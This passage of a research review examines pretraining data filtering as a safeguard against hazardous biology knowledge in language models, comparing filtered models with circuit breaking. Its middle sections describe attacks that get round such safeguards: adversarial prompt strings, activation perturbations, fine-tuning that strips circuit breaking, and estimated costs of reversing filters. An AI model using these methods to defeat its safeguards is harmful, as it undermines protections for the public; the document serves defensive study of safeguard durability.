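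The Strong Filter model loses 1.71 points on MMLU and 0.71 on PIQA. Four of MMLU's subjects, or 7%, are related to biology. If all subjects counted equally, each of those four would have to fall by about 24 points to produce the whole MMLU loss. Some of the loss is therefore probably outside biology or due to chance. The MMLU loss is small compared with the fall on WMDP-Bio.

### Loss of biology as a whole

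A model that lost all of its biology but kept its law and history would do badly on WMDP-Bio simply because it couldn't answer any biology question. To check for this, O'Brien and colleagues scored MMLU's school and college biology questions separately.

The paper plots these biology scores in a bar chart without giving the numbers, and its claim of "no apparent net degradation" covers only capabilities outside biology. The overall MMLU score is a poor substitute because school and college biology are only two of its 57 subjects. A fall of ten points in both would lower an equally weighted average by about a third of a point. The main filtered model scores 0.1 points below the baseline on MMLU, so it could still have become noticeably worse at biology.

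Even exact scores for school and college biology would not cover the subjects closest to the filtered material. The researchers left virology and medical genetics out of this control because those subjects overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That is reasonable, since some of any drop in virology scores would be intended. But the filters also removed a great deal of harmless text on virology and public health, and the model's loss of knowledge it was meant to keep is probably greatest there. The control can show that a model still knows what pupils learn about cells and inheritance, but not whether a medical student could still use it to revise ordinary virology. No other test in the paper measures this.

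A shortage of scientific text in annealing is unlikely to be the main cause of the filtered models' lower scores on WMDP-Bio. During annealing, the Weak Filter setting replaced removed documents to maintain the share of scientific text, while the Strong Filter setting did not. Scores fell by similar amounts in both models.

### Unfamiliarity with the test format

The filter might have removed many biology exams along with other biology text. A model trained on fewer exams could do badly because the format was unfamiliar. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) found that familiarity with a test's format explains much of the difference in scores between language models.

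O'Brien and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity with the multiple-choice format was lowering the filtered model's scores. They fine-tuned the finished baseline and main filtered models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents from MMLU's training set, about 35.55 million tokens. They first screened these documents with the keyword list so that the practice wouldn't teach the filtered subject. If the format had been lowering the scores, practice should have helped the filtered model more than it helped the baseline.

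The practice did not narrow the gap between the models on the Robust questions, which was 9.7 points before it and 9.8 after. The baseline rose from 43.55% to 45.62% and the filtered model from 33.87% to 35.83%. (The starting scores differ slightly from those on the model card.) MMLU scores fell by two to three points in both models, which also suggests that they were already able to answer such questions. The researchers attribute this ability to the Flan tasks in the annealing data. They decided not to add the practice to their main experiments.

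This is a convincing control for the multiple-choice format. It doesn't test familiarity with the cloze format, but unfamiliarity is a less plausible explanation there, because pretraining consists of predicting how a text continues.

### One starting point and one run per setting

The release includes an untrained model. According to its page in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite*, every pretraining run started from this checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights. Models that start from different random weights can end up with somewhat different abilities even when trained on the same text, so using the same starting weights rules out this cause of a gap between the filtered model and the baseline. Other researchers can also train new variants from the same checkpoint.

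Two training runs with the same starting point still differ in more than the missing knowledge. When a filter removes documents, the remaining ones shift position in the training sequence, so the models receive different batches of text from early on. Those differences can affect the result in ways unrelated to biology. Researchers usually estimate such effects by repeating a run with a different random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and document order.

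O'Brien and colleagues published only one training run for each filter setting. The standard errors given above cover the choice of test questions, but not how much a score might change if someone trained the same model again with another seed.

### What the LAMBADA scores show about variation

The best reason to take this seriously is the spread in LAMBADA scores, which range from about 47% to 54% among the baseline and the five filtered models without circuit breaking. LAMBADA has about 5,000 test passages, so the choice of passages would typically shift a score by less than one point. A biology filter is also unlikely to make a model seven points better at finishing passages of general text.

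Most of the spread in LAMBADA scores arises in annealing. Before that stage, the unfiltered model scored 63.03%, and the models with strong and weak filtering scored 60.82% and 60.57%. The paper's Weak Filter and Strong Filter models had the same pretraining filter and differ only in their annealing data, but they finish at 54.05% and 47.29%. The practice on multiple-choice questions, which used less than 0.01% as many tokens as the original training, then raised the baseline to 61.58% and the main filtered model to 61.73%, almost eliminating the difference between them. LAMBADA scores in this suite seem to depend heavily on the last data a model was trained on, so they are a poor guide to lasting differences in reading ability.

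The two models with weak filtering in annealing have the highest scores. The replacement documents might have helped them, or the result might be luck, and one run per setting is not enough to tell. The baseline's score is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as 47.08% in one table and 51.87% in another. With the higher figure, the main filtered model's advantage shrinks from seven points to about two.

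Variation of this size probably does not explain the nine-point fall on WMDP-Bio, because scores on the other tests are much steadier. Across the same six models, they vary by 0.6 points on HellaSwag, 1.8 on MMLU and 2.6 on PIQA. All four models with the heavier filters score at least six points below the baseline on the Robust questions and at least nine points below it on the cloze questions. These four models are not exact repeats of one another, but chance alone is unlikely to put all of them so far below the baseline.

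The baseline is the weak point because every comparison uses it. Its cloze score hardly changed during annealing, from 36.06% to 36.34%, and the filtered models were already about ten points behind it when annealing began. Its Robust score rose more, from 38.25% to 42.97%. The strongly filtered model was only about five points behind on Robust before annealing, so close to half of the final Robust gap appeared during annealing, when LAMBADA scores also changed most. The cloze result is therefore more reliable than the Robust result.

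Repeating the annealing stage would help show how much scores vary between separate runs, and it would take fairly little compute. The stage uses 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens, so one repeat would take roughly 1,400 GPU-hours, compared with 15,632 for a full run. The unfiltered checkpoint from before annealing and the unfiltered annealing data are both public, so other groups could repeat the stage for the baseline. EleutherAI also published 101 checkpoints for each pretraining run and 11 for each annealing run. Scoring neighbouring checkpoints would give a rough idea of how much scores on each test fluctuate, although it would probably understate the variation between separate runs.

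### No model with random text removed

The O'Brien and colleagues collection also lacks a control model trained after removing the same amount of text at random. The filtered models were trained on some text more than once to match the baseline's token count, and this loss of variety might lower their WMDP-Bio scores regardless of what the removed text was about. If the control model scored like the baseline, the content of the removed documents would have to be the cause of the filtered models' lower scores.

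Random removal would probably have little effect, because it would leave more than nine-tenths of the target documents in the data. The general scores also stayed steady, so there is no sign that the repetition did harm. The extra-weak filter provides better evidence that the quantity of missing text does not explain the fall in the cloze score. It removed far less text than the other filters, so if quantity were the cause, the fall should have been much smaller. The score still fell by 6.97 points, compared with 9.57 for the main filtered model.

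Random removal would take out little of the surrounding science, so a stricter control would remove an equal amount of scientific text on another subject, or of ordinary biology unrelated to the target. This would show how much of the drop in performance comes from losing the surrounding science.

| Rival explanation for a low target score | Control | Applied? |
|---|---|---|
| Less training | Same number of training tokens | Yes |
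| Different design or training settings | Same architecture and settings | Yes |
| Different initial weights | One random starting checkpoint for all pretraining runs | Yes |
| General damage | MMLU without biology, PIQA, LAMBADA, HellaSwag | Yes, though LAMBADA is too unstable to show small changes |
| Loss of all biology | School and college biology questions | Yes, but only as a chart, and without virology or medical genetics |
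| Less scientific text | Replacement of removed documents with cleared ones | Partly, in annealing only |
| Unfamiliar test format | Extra practice on multiple-choice questions | Yes, for the baseline and main filtered model |
| Clues in the answers | Robust and cloze versions of WMDP-Bio | Yes, though some clues remain in the Robust version |
| Suppressed rather than missing knowledge | Fine-tuning attacks | Yes |
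| Variation between training runs | Repeat runs with other random seeds | No |
| Less varied text, whatever its subject | Random removal of an equal amount of text | No, though the extra-weak filter gives indirect evidence |
| Loss of the surrounding science | Removal of an equal amount of other scientific text | No |

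## Fine-tuning and in-context tests on the 6.9-billion-parameter models

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models and the circuit-broken copies of the baseline to find out which safeguard lasts longer. Some attacks changed only the prompt, and others changed the activations or the weights. The researchers also tested what happens when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt.

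### How the comparison safeguards work

To apply circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues (2024) developed, a developer needs one set of texts about the target and another about subjects the model should keep. For a text *x*, let *h*(*x*) be the activation that the original model computes at some layer, and *h*′(*x*) the activation at the same layer once the safeguard is in place. Both are long lists of numbers, which one can picture as arrows in a space with many dimensions. The training has two aims:

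- for harmless text, keep *h*′(*x*) as close as possible to *h*(*x*);
- for target text, make *h*′(*x*) perpendicular to *h*(*x*), so that the cosine of the angle between them is zero.

Later layers take in an activation mostly through weighted sums of its numbers. If the new activation is perpendicular to the old one, the sums that used to pick up information about the subject should no longer do so. O'Brien and colleagues trained the safeguard at six of the model's 32 layers with low-rank adapters, which are small trainable corrections to a layer's weights. The adapters leave the original weights in place, so the knowledge is probably still in the model.

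Latent adversarial training adds a search to each step of this process. An optimiser looks for a perturbation of the activations that makes the model produce the unwanted output, and the developer then updates the weights so that the model avoids that output despite the perturbation. The perturbations may bring out suppressed abilities that no known prompt elicits, so the training can counter those as well.

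O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because Che and colleagues (2025) had found it the leading method for tamper resistance. They added latent adversarial training because Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) had reported modest further gains from it. They left out TAR, a method from Tamirisa and colleagues that trains a model against simulated tampering, because it is expensive and delicate to run. In earlier tests, TAR had also resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. The experiments therefore compare filtering with one family of post-training safeguards, though probably a strong one.

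### Prompts and altered activations

The simplest attack is few-shot prompting, in which the attacker puts worked examples before the question. O'Brien and colleagues used 16 other questions with their answers. The filtered models gave fewer correct answers than the baseline but more than the circuit-broken models. The examples may have helped the filtered models by showing what right answers tend to look like, since 16 answers can't cover much of the subject.

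A second attack put a string of characters in front of each question, which a program had optimised to make the model answer 32 other questions correctly. On average, the filtered models resisted this attack better than the circuit-broken ones. A well-chosen string might partly restore processing that a safeguard has scrambled, but it cannot supply facts that the model never learned.

The researchers also changed the models' activations directly, again using 32 other questions to find the most helpful change. This attack was surprisingly effective against the filtered models in the multiple-choice format but not in the cloze format. The baseline with circuit breaking and latent adversarial training resisted it better than the filtered models in multiple choice, but worse in cloze. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the altered activations taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice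 questions, which fits the evidence that WMDP-Bio's answer choices contain clues. Latent adversarial training helped, as expected, since it prepares a model for attacks of this type.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to few-shot prompts and to altered activations, but made little difference to their resistance to fine-tuning. Their results on other tests stayed about the same.

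### Fine-tuning on the target papers

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on two passes through Li and colleagues' 24,453 papers about the target, for a total of about 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They did four runs, training all the weights in two and only low-rank adapters in the other two. Mixing in Wikipedia text did not make the attack stronger, so they report only the runs without it.

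This is a demanding test because Li and colleagues wrote the WMDP-Bio questions from papers in the same collection, so the collection covers the material that the questions test.

The circuit-broken models returned to the baseline's level after a small amount of this training. The filtered models improved much more slowly. In their blog post, O'Brien and colleagues write that after 300 million tokens the filtered models were "still noticeably worse" on WMDP-Bio than the baseline. They published the scores after the attack only as curves, so the remaining gap is hard to measure exactly.

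The post also doesn't make clear whether it means the baseline model before or after fine-tuning, which raised every model's score, including the baseline's. If it means the original baseline, this attack needs more than 305 million tokens to bring the filtered models up to that score. If it means the fine-tuned baseline, the filtered models may have reached the original score during the attack, but they would still have been worse than the model an attacker could have made from the unfiltered version.

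The filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, or about 42 billion tokens if they were of average length. One pass through the papers used in the attack supplies about 152 million tokens, less than 1% of that. Some of the resistance may therefore come from the models' lack of background in ordinary biology.

O'Brien and colleagues describe the result as an improvement of more than an order of magnitude over post-training safeguards. This refers to how long the safeguards last, since the filtered models were still behind after 10,000 steps and earlier methods fail within several hundred. The attack was also longer than those in earlier work, but by a smaller factor. Of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list for comparison, Łucki and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned for the most steps, 3,000. Qi and colleagues (2024) used only 1,000 steps but larger batches, so they processed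 up to 64,000 examples, counting repeats. The attack on the filtered models used 160,000, or 2.5 times as many.

### Fine-tuning on the documents that the filter removed

An attacker might not have a collection of papers that matches the test so well. O'Brien and colleagues added an experiment with different text to the version of their paper published at the ICLR conference in 2026. They fine-tuned the baseline and the main filtered model on the 80,000 annealing documents that their classifier had rated most likely to contain target knowledge.

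At 150 million tokens, training on the papers produced noticeably higher WMDP-Bio scores than training on the removed documents, especially in the cloze format. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that training on the papers is an efficient attack and that the main experiment was therefore a hard test. They expect the difference to shrink if an attacker has everything the filter removed, not just the top-scoring part.

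Recovery also depends on more than the number of tokens, since two datasets of the same size, both chosen for their closeness to the target, had different effects. But the test questions came from the papers, so the papers' advantage might be smaller on a test written from other material. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the papers' quality rather than their match with the test.

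### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

O'Brien and colleagues then repeated the main attack with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of the papers. This test imitates a company adapting a model to its own harmless documents. It is also the easiest kind of fine-tuning attack to prepare, since it needs no text about the target.

During fine-tuning on WikiText, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, with or without latent adversarial training, while the filtered models' scores on the target subject did not change. WikiText can hardly have taught the circuit-broken models the subject, because the filtered models would then have learned it too. The circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge, and the fine-tuning only removed what was suppressing it.

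The opposite inference is less safe, because a model can still contain the knowledge even if fine-tuning on unrelated text does not restore it. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives an example from representation misdirection, a family of unlearning methods that also work by changing a model's activations for target text. Fine-tuning the unlearned models on WikiText did not restore their WMDP knowledge, so that test alone would not have distinguished them from the filtered models. A small number of texts about the target restored the knowledge fully, and so did a small number of texts on related biology.

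Two results together are therefore the evidence that the filtered models lack the knowledge. Unrelated text did not help them, and hundreds of millions of tokens of highly relevant text helped them only slowly. O'Brien and colleagues report no fine-tuning runs on ordinary biology alone. Such a run would show whether a university or drug company could accidentally restore part of the target knowledge by training a filtered model on its own harmless papers.

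### Answering with the source text in the prompt

A model can use a fact it hasn't learned if the fact is in its prompt. Many AI systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt, and a user can also paste in a document. To test how models use information supplied this way, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the target papers and had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

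Each model answered the questions twice. In the closed-book version it saw only the question and the possible answers, and in the open-book version it also saw the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version but did nearly as well as the baseline with the abstract, so filtering gives almost no protection when someone supplies the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine the text with its own knowledge.

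The closed-book score suggests that the answer choices in the new questions contain fewer clues than those in WMDP-Bio. It also supports the view that the filtered models have little knowledge of the papers' contents. The questions all come from the same collection of papers, so they don't test related knowledge outside it.

Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when an abstract in the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking responds to any text about the target topic, so an abstract triggers the same scrambling as a question. The abstracts come from the papers that Li and colleagues compiled for unlearning experiments, so they may closely resemble the text used to train the safeguard. Circuit breaking might respond less reliably to documents written in a different style.

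None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text, as expected from the separate results. Fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking, and the supplied abstract then provides what the filtering left out. Combining filtering and circuit breaking therefore protects an open-weight model against people who prompt it or alter its activations, but much less against someone who can fine-tune it and already has the right documents.

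How much this matters depends on how much the model helps someone who already has the documents. O'Brien and colleagues argue that it may add little, because a person with a search tool could read the results directly. This is convincing when an abstract states the answer, but less convincing for long technical papers that a novice couldn't follow without help, which the open-book test doesn't cover. The test also always gives the model the right passage, whereas a real search would return irrelevant and conflicting material too.

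The same result could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could train a filtered model and connect it to a database of the missing material only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. An open-weight developer cannot enforce that restriction.

### The failed attempt to add false documents

A model that learned false facts about a subject might resist fine-tuning more than one that never learned the subject, since an attacker would have to correct the errors as well as fill the gaps. Anthropic researchers had shown in 2025 that training on artificial documents can change what a model treats as true. O'Brien and colleagues tried to use this kind of training to strengthen a filtered model.

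The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the target papers in two ways. The weakly corrupted version contained errors that a non-expert was not meant to notice. The strongly corrupted version changed the text radically and filled it with references to school-level cell biology. They mixed each version into the annealing data of a model with strong filtering and repeated the earlier attacks.

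The false documents were of little use. On multiple-choice questions, they made the models slightly slower to learn the subject during fine-tuning. On the other tests they did not help, and they often raised the models' scores on the target, which they were meant to lower.

A text full of errors should not teach a model the right answers, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents familiarised the models with the vocabulary and style of biology, which let them make better use of the clues in the test. They also think it was a mistake to have Claude rewrite each paper separately, without an overall plan for the false version of the subject. The errors were probably inconsistent from one document to the next, so the models did not learn a coherent set of false claims.

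The measurement may therefore explain part of the failure, because WMDP-Bio cannot distinguish a model that knows more biology from one that has become better at guessing. Another way of going beyond filtering has shown more promise in smaller models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. At one billion parameters, recovering that knowledge took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did after filtering alone.

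### The price of reversing the filter

Filtering outlasted the post-training safeguards, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that reversing it in a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost less than $100 (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also helped produce the Deep Ignorance models.

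Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run that trains all the weights costs about $50. They base this on a remark by O'Brien and colleagues, who describe their four fine-tuning runs and then say that "these attacks" took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 GPU-hours. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for all four runs and allow close to 10 hours for the single run, at $5 an hour.

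The wording could also mean that each attack took 17 hours. One run would then cost 34 × $5 = $170, and the claim of less than $100 would be wrong. The amount of computation provides a check. O'Brien and colleagues measured about 8.32 operations per parameter and token in pretraining. If the same figure holds for fine-tuning, one run takes

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹ parameters) × (3.05 × 10⁸ tokens) ≈ 1.74 × 10¹⁹ operations.

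Each H100 processor performed about 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during pretraining, and an H200 computes at about the same speed. At that speed, one run would take about 8.7 GPU-hours, or 4.3 hours on two processors, and four runs would take about 17 hours. The close match favours Maiwald and colleagues' reading but does not prove it, because fine-tuning code is often less efficient than code optimised for a large pretraining run. At a quarter of the pretraining speed, a single run would take 17 hours.

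More importantly, the $50, or $170, is the price of an attack that only partly restored the filtered models' performance. Maiwald and colleagues write that it takes up to 305 million tokens to "recover the lost performance". O'Brien and colleagues, who ran the attack, do not claim this, since their filtered models were still worse than the baseline when it ended. Nobody has published the price of a full recovery for these models.

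Even so, the price of computing time is unlikely to stop an attacker. At about $43 for 305 million tokens, $1,000 would pay for roughly 7 billion. Training on that many would mean going through the 24,453 papers about 46 times, and each repetition is likely to teach a model less than the one before. An attacker would need more text about the subject to make good use of the extra computing time.

O'Brien and colleagues made this argument in 2025, before Maiwald and colleagues published their estimate. They pointed out that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they estimated that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require a good deal of expert help. In the footnote with their calculation, Maiwald and colleagues say they assume a suitable dataset is readily available, which it may not be. They add that some attackers may not know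 how to fine-tune a language model. The $50 figure is for computing time and the $200,000 figure is for data, so the two groups disagree less about the facts than the gap between the figures suggests.

The $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would have to spend on data, because it also covers the test questions and subjects besides biology. The papers came from a public database, and researchers can apply to Li and colleagues for the finished collection, so someone else has already paid much of the data cost for this proxy knowledge. This may not hold for truly dangerous knowledge, since less of it is public and fewer people can recognise it. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the effort put into such a dataset and its effect in fine-tuning is poorly understood.

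The case for filtering as a safeguard is therefore strongest for subjects on which good text is rare or secret, and weakest where anyone can download the missing material. For example, the sequences missing from the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained themselves are mostly public, and fine-tuning restored the lost performance.

### Why an unsuccessful attack proves less than a successful one

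Circuit breaking failed under fine-tuning, and this settles the matter for that safeguard, because one working attack is enough to show that an attacker can succeed. The filtered models' resistance is harder to interpret. Let *F*ₐ(*n*) be a filtered model's score after an attack *a* that uses *n* tokens. A developer needs to know the highest score that any attack of that size could reach, but researchers can only measure the attacks they try. Since the tested attack is one of the possible ones,

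max over all attacks *a* of *F*ₐ(*n*) ≥ *F*<sub>tested</sub>(*n*).

The measured score is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could recover. If a filtered model reached a hypothetical 40% after 305 million tokens, an attacker with the same token budget could reach 40%, and possibly more.

O'Brien and colleagues say that they tuned their attacks to be as strong as they could make them, and that other attacks would probably still recover more. Their results are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, and they make that bound lower than necessary by plotting the average of the four fine-tuning runs. An attacker would keep only the best model. If the runs with low-rank adapters taught the models less than the runs that trained all the weights, the average understates the strongest attack in the study.

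Some evidence also suggests that better-chosen data could make an attack more efficient. *Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data, fine-tuned the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, 85% of them from the target papers. It then estimated how much each token had contributed to the model's performance on the Robust questions. Repeating the fine-tuning without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's loss (a measure of its error) on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed.

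Much of the benefit of that dataset therefore came from a small part of it. The experiment removed the best tokens but didn't train a model on them alone, so it doesn't show how far an attacker could reduce the number of training tokens. But it suggests that 305 million tokens may be a poor estimate of how much text a well-prepared attacker would need.

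## Series of smaller models: effects of scale and of other pretraining methods

The Deep Ignorance models are all one size, so they can't show whether filtering would protect a larger model better or worse. A larger model learns more from each example, so it might pick up the target subject from the few documents that a filter misses, and relearn the rest faster under attack. But a larger unfiltered model learns more specialised facts, so filtering could remove more. Researchers test which effect is stronger by training the same design at several sizes, with and without filtering, and looking for a trend.

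Small models make this possible with much less computing power. The series below all use about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found makes the best use of computing power. Training takes an estimated 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*² operations, which grows with the square of its size. A model with 113 million parameters takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. The same estimate for one Deep Ignorance model is 2.3 × 10²², enough to train about 15,000 of the small ones.

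### Loss on text and the recovery cost

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as the target subject for filtering. Below the largest size, even the unfiltered models did too poorly on multiple-choice medical questions to show whether filtering had worked.

Researchers therefore measure corpus loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on. For a text of *N* tokens,

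*L* = −(1/*N*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … ],

with one term for each token, given all the tokens before it. Lower is better. If one model's loss is higher than another's by *d*, it gives the correct next token a probability that is lower by a factor of *e*<sup>*d*</sup> on average (the geometric mean). Unlike an exam score, the loss has no floor at chance level, and it registers small improvements long before a model can pick the right answer out of four.

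Rathi and Radford measured loss on PubMed articles for medicine. For biology, the subject closest to medicine that the models were meant to keep, they used papers from bioRxiv, where biologists post their work before review. A related measure, task loss, applies the same formula to the correct answer to an exam question in the cloze format. Task loss is closer to a test of knowledge than loss on articles is, but it still works for weak models.

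The recovery cost introduced earlier can now be defined in terms of loss. Let θ be the weights of the filtered model, θ<sub>*a*</sub>(*n*) its weights after fine-tuning attack *a* has used *n* tokens, and θ<sub>*U*</sub> the weights of the unfiltered baseline. With *L*<sub>T</sub> for the loss on held-out target text, the recovery cost is

*R* = min { *n* : *L*<sub>T</sub>(θ<sub>*a*</sub>(*n*)) ≤ *L*<sub>T</sub>(θ<sub>*U*</sub>) for some attack *a* }.

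*R* is the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens needed to bring target loss down to the unfiltered baseline's or lower. Researchers try a range of learning rates (which set how far each update moves the weights) and use the one that needs the fewest tokens. The measured value is an upper bound on *R*. It is also useful to divide *R* by the number of pretraining tokens, or by the *R* of an ordinary filtered model of the same size.

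The baseline in this definition has had no fine-tuning. This matters because fine-tuning on medical articles lowers the loss by teaching a model the layout, phrasing and common vocabulary of such articles as well as medicine.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Most filters remove whole documents, but a document on another subject can still contain a few sentences about medicine. In FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages that Rathi and Radford used for pretraining, only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. About half of the tokens in the documents that their classifier labeled medical were not medical. A document filter therefore has to either leave in scattered medical passages or remove a lot of harmless text.

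Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens in two ways, neither of which trains the model to predict medical tokens. Loss masking keeps those tokens in the text as context, while removal replaces each one with a placeholder. Masking leaves sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical tokens in them.

The hard part is labelling billions of tokens, since a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford began with an existing 9-billion-parameter model and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which people can interpret. They found about 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and the label could then spread to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations, so it covered phrases as well as keywords.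 Running this method on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used it to label a sample and trained a classifier that needs much less. That classifier uses two small language models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, so it has the context on both sides of a word.

To compare the two kinds of filter fairly, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters and varied how much text they removed, from 3% to 50% of tokens. When both filters lowered performance on medicine by the same amount, token filtering lowered performance on biology less.

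They then measured how the effect changes with model size by estimating, for each filtered model, how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both fractions shrank as model size increased.

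The 7,000 figure is less certain than it looks, because it seems to extend the baseline's trend line beyond the models that define it. Under the 20-tokens rule, an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the largest model's computation would have about 22 million parameters. The smallest model in the series has 61 million and took about 1/890 of the largest model's computation. The document-filtering figure corresponds to an unfiltered model of about 330 million parameters, which is well within the range of the series.

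The 1.8-billion-parameter models were large enough to test with exam questions. After training on multiple-choice questions, the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did about as well as the baseline on subjects outside biology and medicine. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford also turned the models into simple chatbots and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 judge their answers to common health questions. The token-filtered models answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the baseline. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all of the filtered models gave answers about low temperatures.

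Filtering might leave a model knowing too little about a subject to recognise and refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their chatbots to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the baseline, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that refusal is easy to learn when it only requires telling familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Their probe results support this, since models trained with token filtering could still distinguish medicine from other subjects but were poor at distinguishing between branches of medicine.

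Two further experiments in the series tested mistakes a developer could easily make. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. Randomly flipping a small share of the classifier's labels also weakened the filter considerably. Removing more text can compensate for a poor classifier, but this made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better than document filtering did. Rathi and Radford attacked every model by fine-tuning it on PubMed articles, and compared filtering with RMU, a representation misdirection method that pushes activations on target text towards a random direction. At 1.8 billion parameters, reaching the baseline's medical loss took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. They plot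 the fine-tuning needed for recovery as a share of pretraining and give no token counts in the text.

The factor of 1.5 for document filtering is surprisingly small compared with the Deep Ignorance result, where document filtering outlasted post-training safeguards by more than an order of magnitude. Later work that measures recovery by loss on PubMed text shows the same pattern.

### Putting a subject in a removable part of the model

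Filtering happens before training, so a developer who wants models with and without knowledge of a subject has to train twice. Some researchers have looked for ways to get the resistance of a filtered model without training each version separately.

One earlier method uses distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one. Lee and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a new network. The unlearned model's outputs no longer show the suppressed knowledge, so the new network is unlikely to learn it. According to Rathi and Radford, the result can match a model trained only on harmless data. The method requires a model that has already been trained. The unlearning must also be thorough, because any knowledge that still shows in the outputs can pass to the new network.

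Selective gradient masking (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) is another forerunner. During training, the optimiser uses gradients to update each weight. The method restricts the gradients from target text to a chosen set of weights, which the developer can later delete. Glarou and Jaggi note in their review of earlier work that this can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach, known as gradient routing, to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. Each layer of an ordinary language model contains a block of artificial neurons that processes one token at a time. GRAM adds four small blocks to each layer, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code.

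Training depends on the label of each batch:

- On text about one of the four subjects, the main network and that subject's block both process the text. The optimiser always updates the block, but updates the main network only half the time.
- On all other text, the optimiser updates the main network. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen block is also active and gets updated, so that the main network works well with or without it.

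After training, the developer can switch off any combination of blocks, so one training run gives 16 versions of the model. The developer could delete the blocks for dangerous subjects before publishing the weights.

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with models trained on filtered data at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The four subjects together made up only about 1% of the training data. They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of the baseline's training needed to reach a given model's loss. A model with a ratio of 0.5 is only as good as the baseline was halfway through training. The ratio is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown, but it compares a model with earlier points in one training run rather than with smaller models.

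In a small test on children's stories, with four story topics as targets and three training runs per method, filtered models had an average compute ratio of 0.78 on the missing topics. GRAM with the relevant blocks switched off had 0.77. After brief fine-tuning on those topics, both rose to about 0.86, while an unlearned model rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost level with the baseline. The ratios stay fairly high even without the target topics because children's stories are so similar that a model can learn most of what helps it predict the target stories from the rest of the collection.

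GRAM has a clear advantage over filtering when labels are missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data for models with 400 million parameters. The filter treated unlabelled text as harmless, and the filtered models' ratio on the target subjects was 0.85. The ratio for GRAM, slightly modified for this test, was 0.60. The comparison uses three training runs per method. GRAM probably did better because once a block has started to specialise in a subject, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled text on that subject. For a developer whose classifier misses many documents, this may be a better reason to use GRAM than the saving in computation.

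### Training against the removed text

DETER, a method from Glarou and Jaggi, trains a model on filtered data and periodically also trains it to be bad at predicting some of the documents that the filter removed.

They too chose medicine as the target and FineWeb-Edu as the data. They ranked the documents with a classifier and removed the most medical ones, amounting to 20% of all tokens. In a test on labelled documents, this filter removed 99% of the medical ones, but fewer than half of the documents it removed were medical. For the training against medicine, they used only the top-ranked documents, amounting to 5% of tokens, and about 94% of these were medical by the same test. Including a harmless document in this set does more damage than filtering it out, because the model is trained to predict it badly.

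After every 50 ordinary updates, the optimiser makes one update in the opposite direction, called gradient ascent, which makes the medical text less likely. Unlearning researchers have often found that gradient ascent damages a finished model's general abilities. In DETER, the ordinary updates in between can repair such damage, but they contain almost no medical text that could restore the model's medical abilities. The additional updates raise training computation by about 2%.

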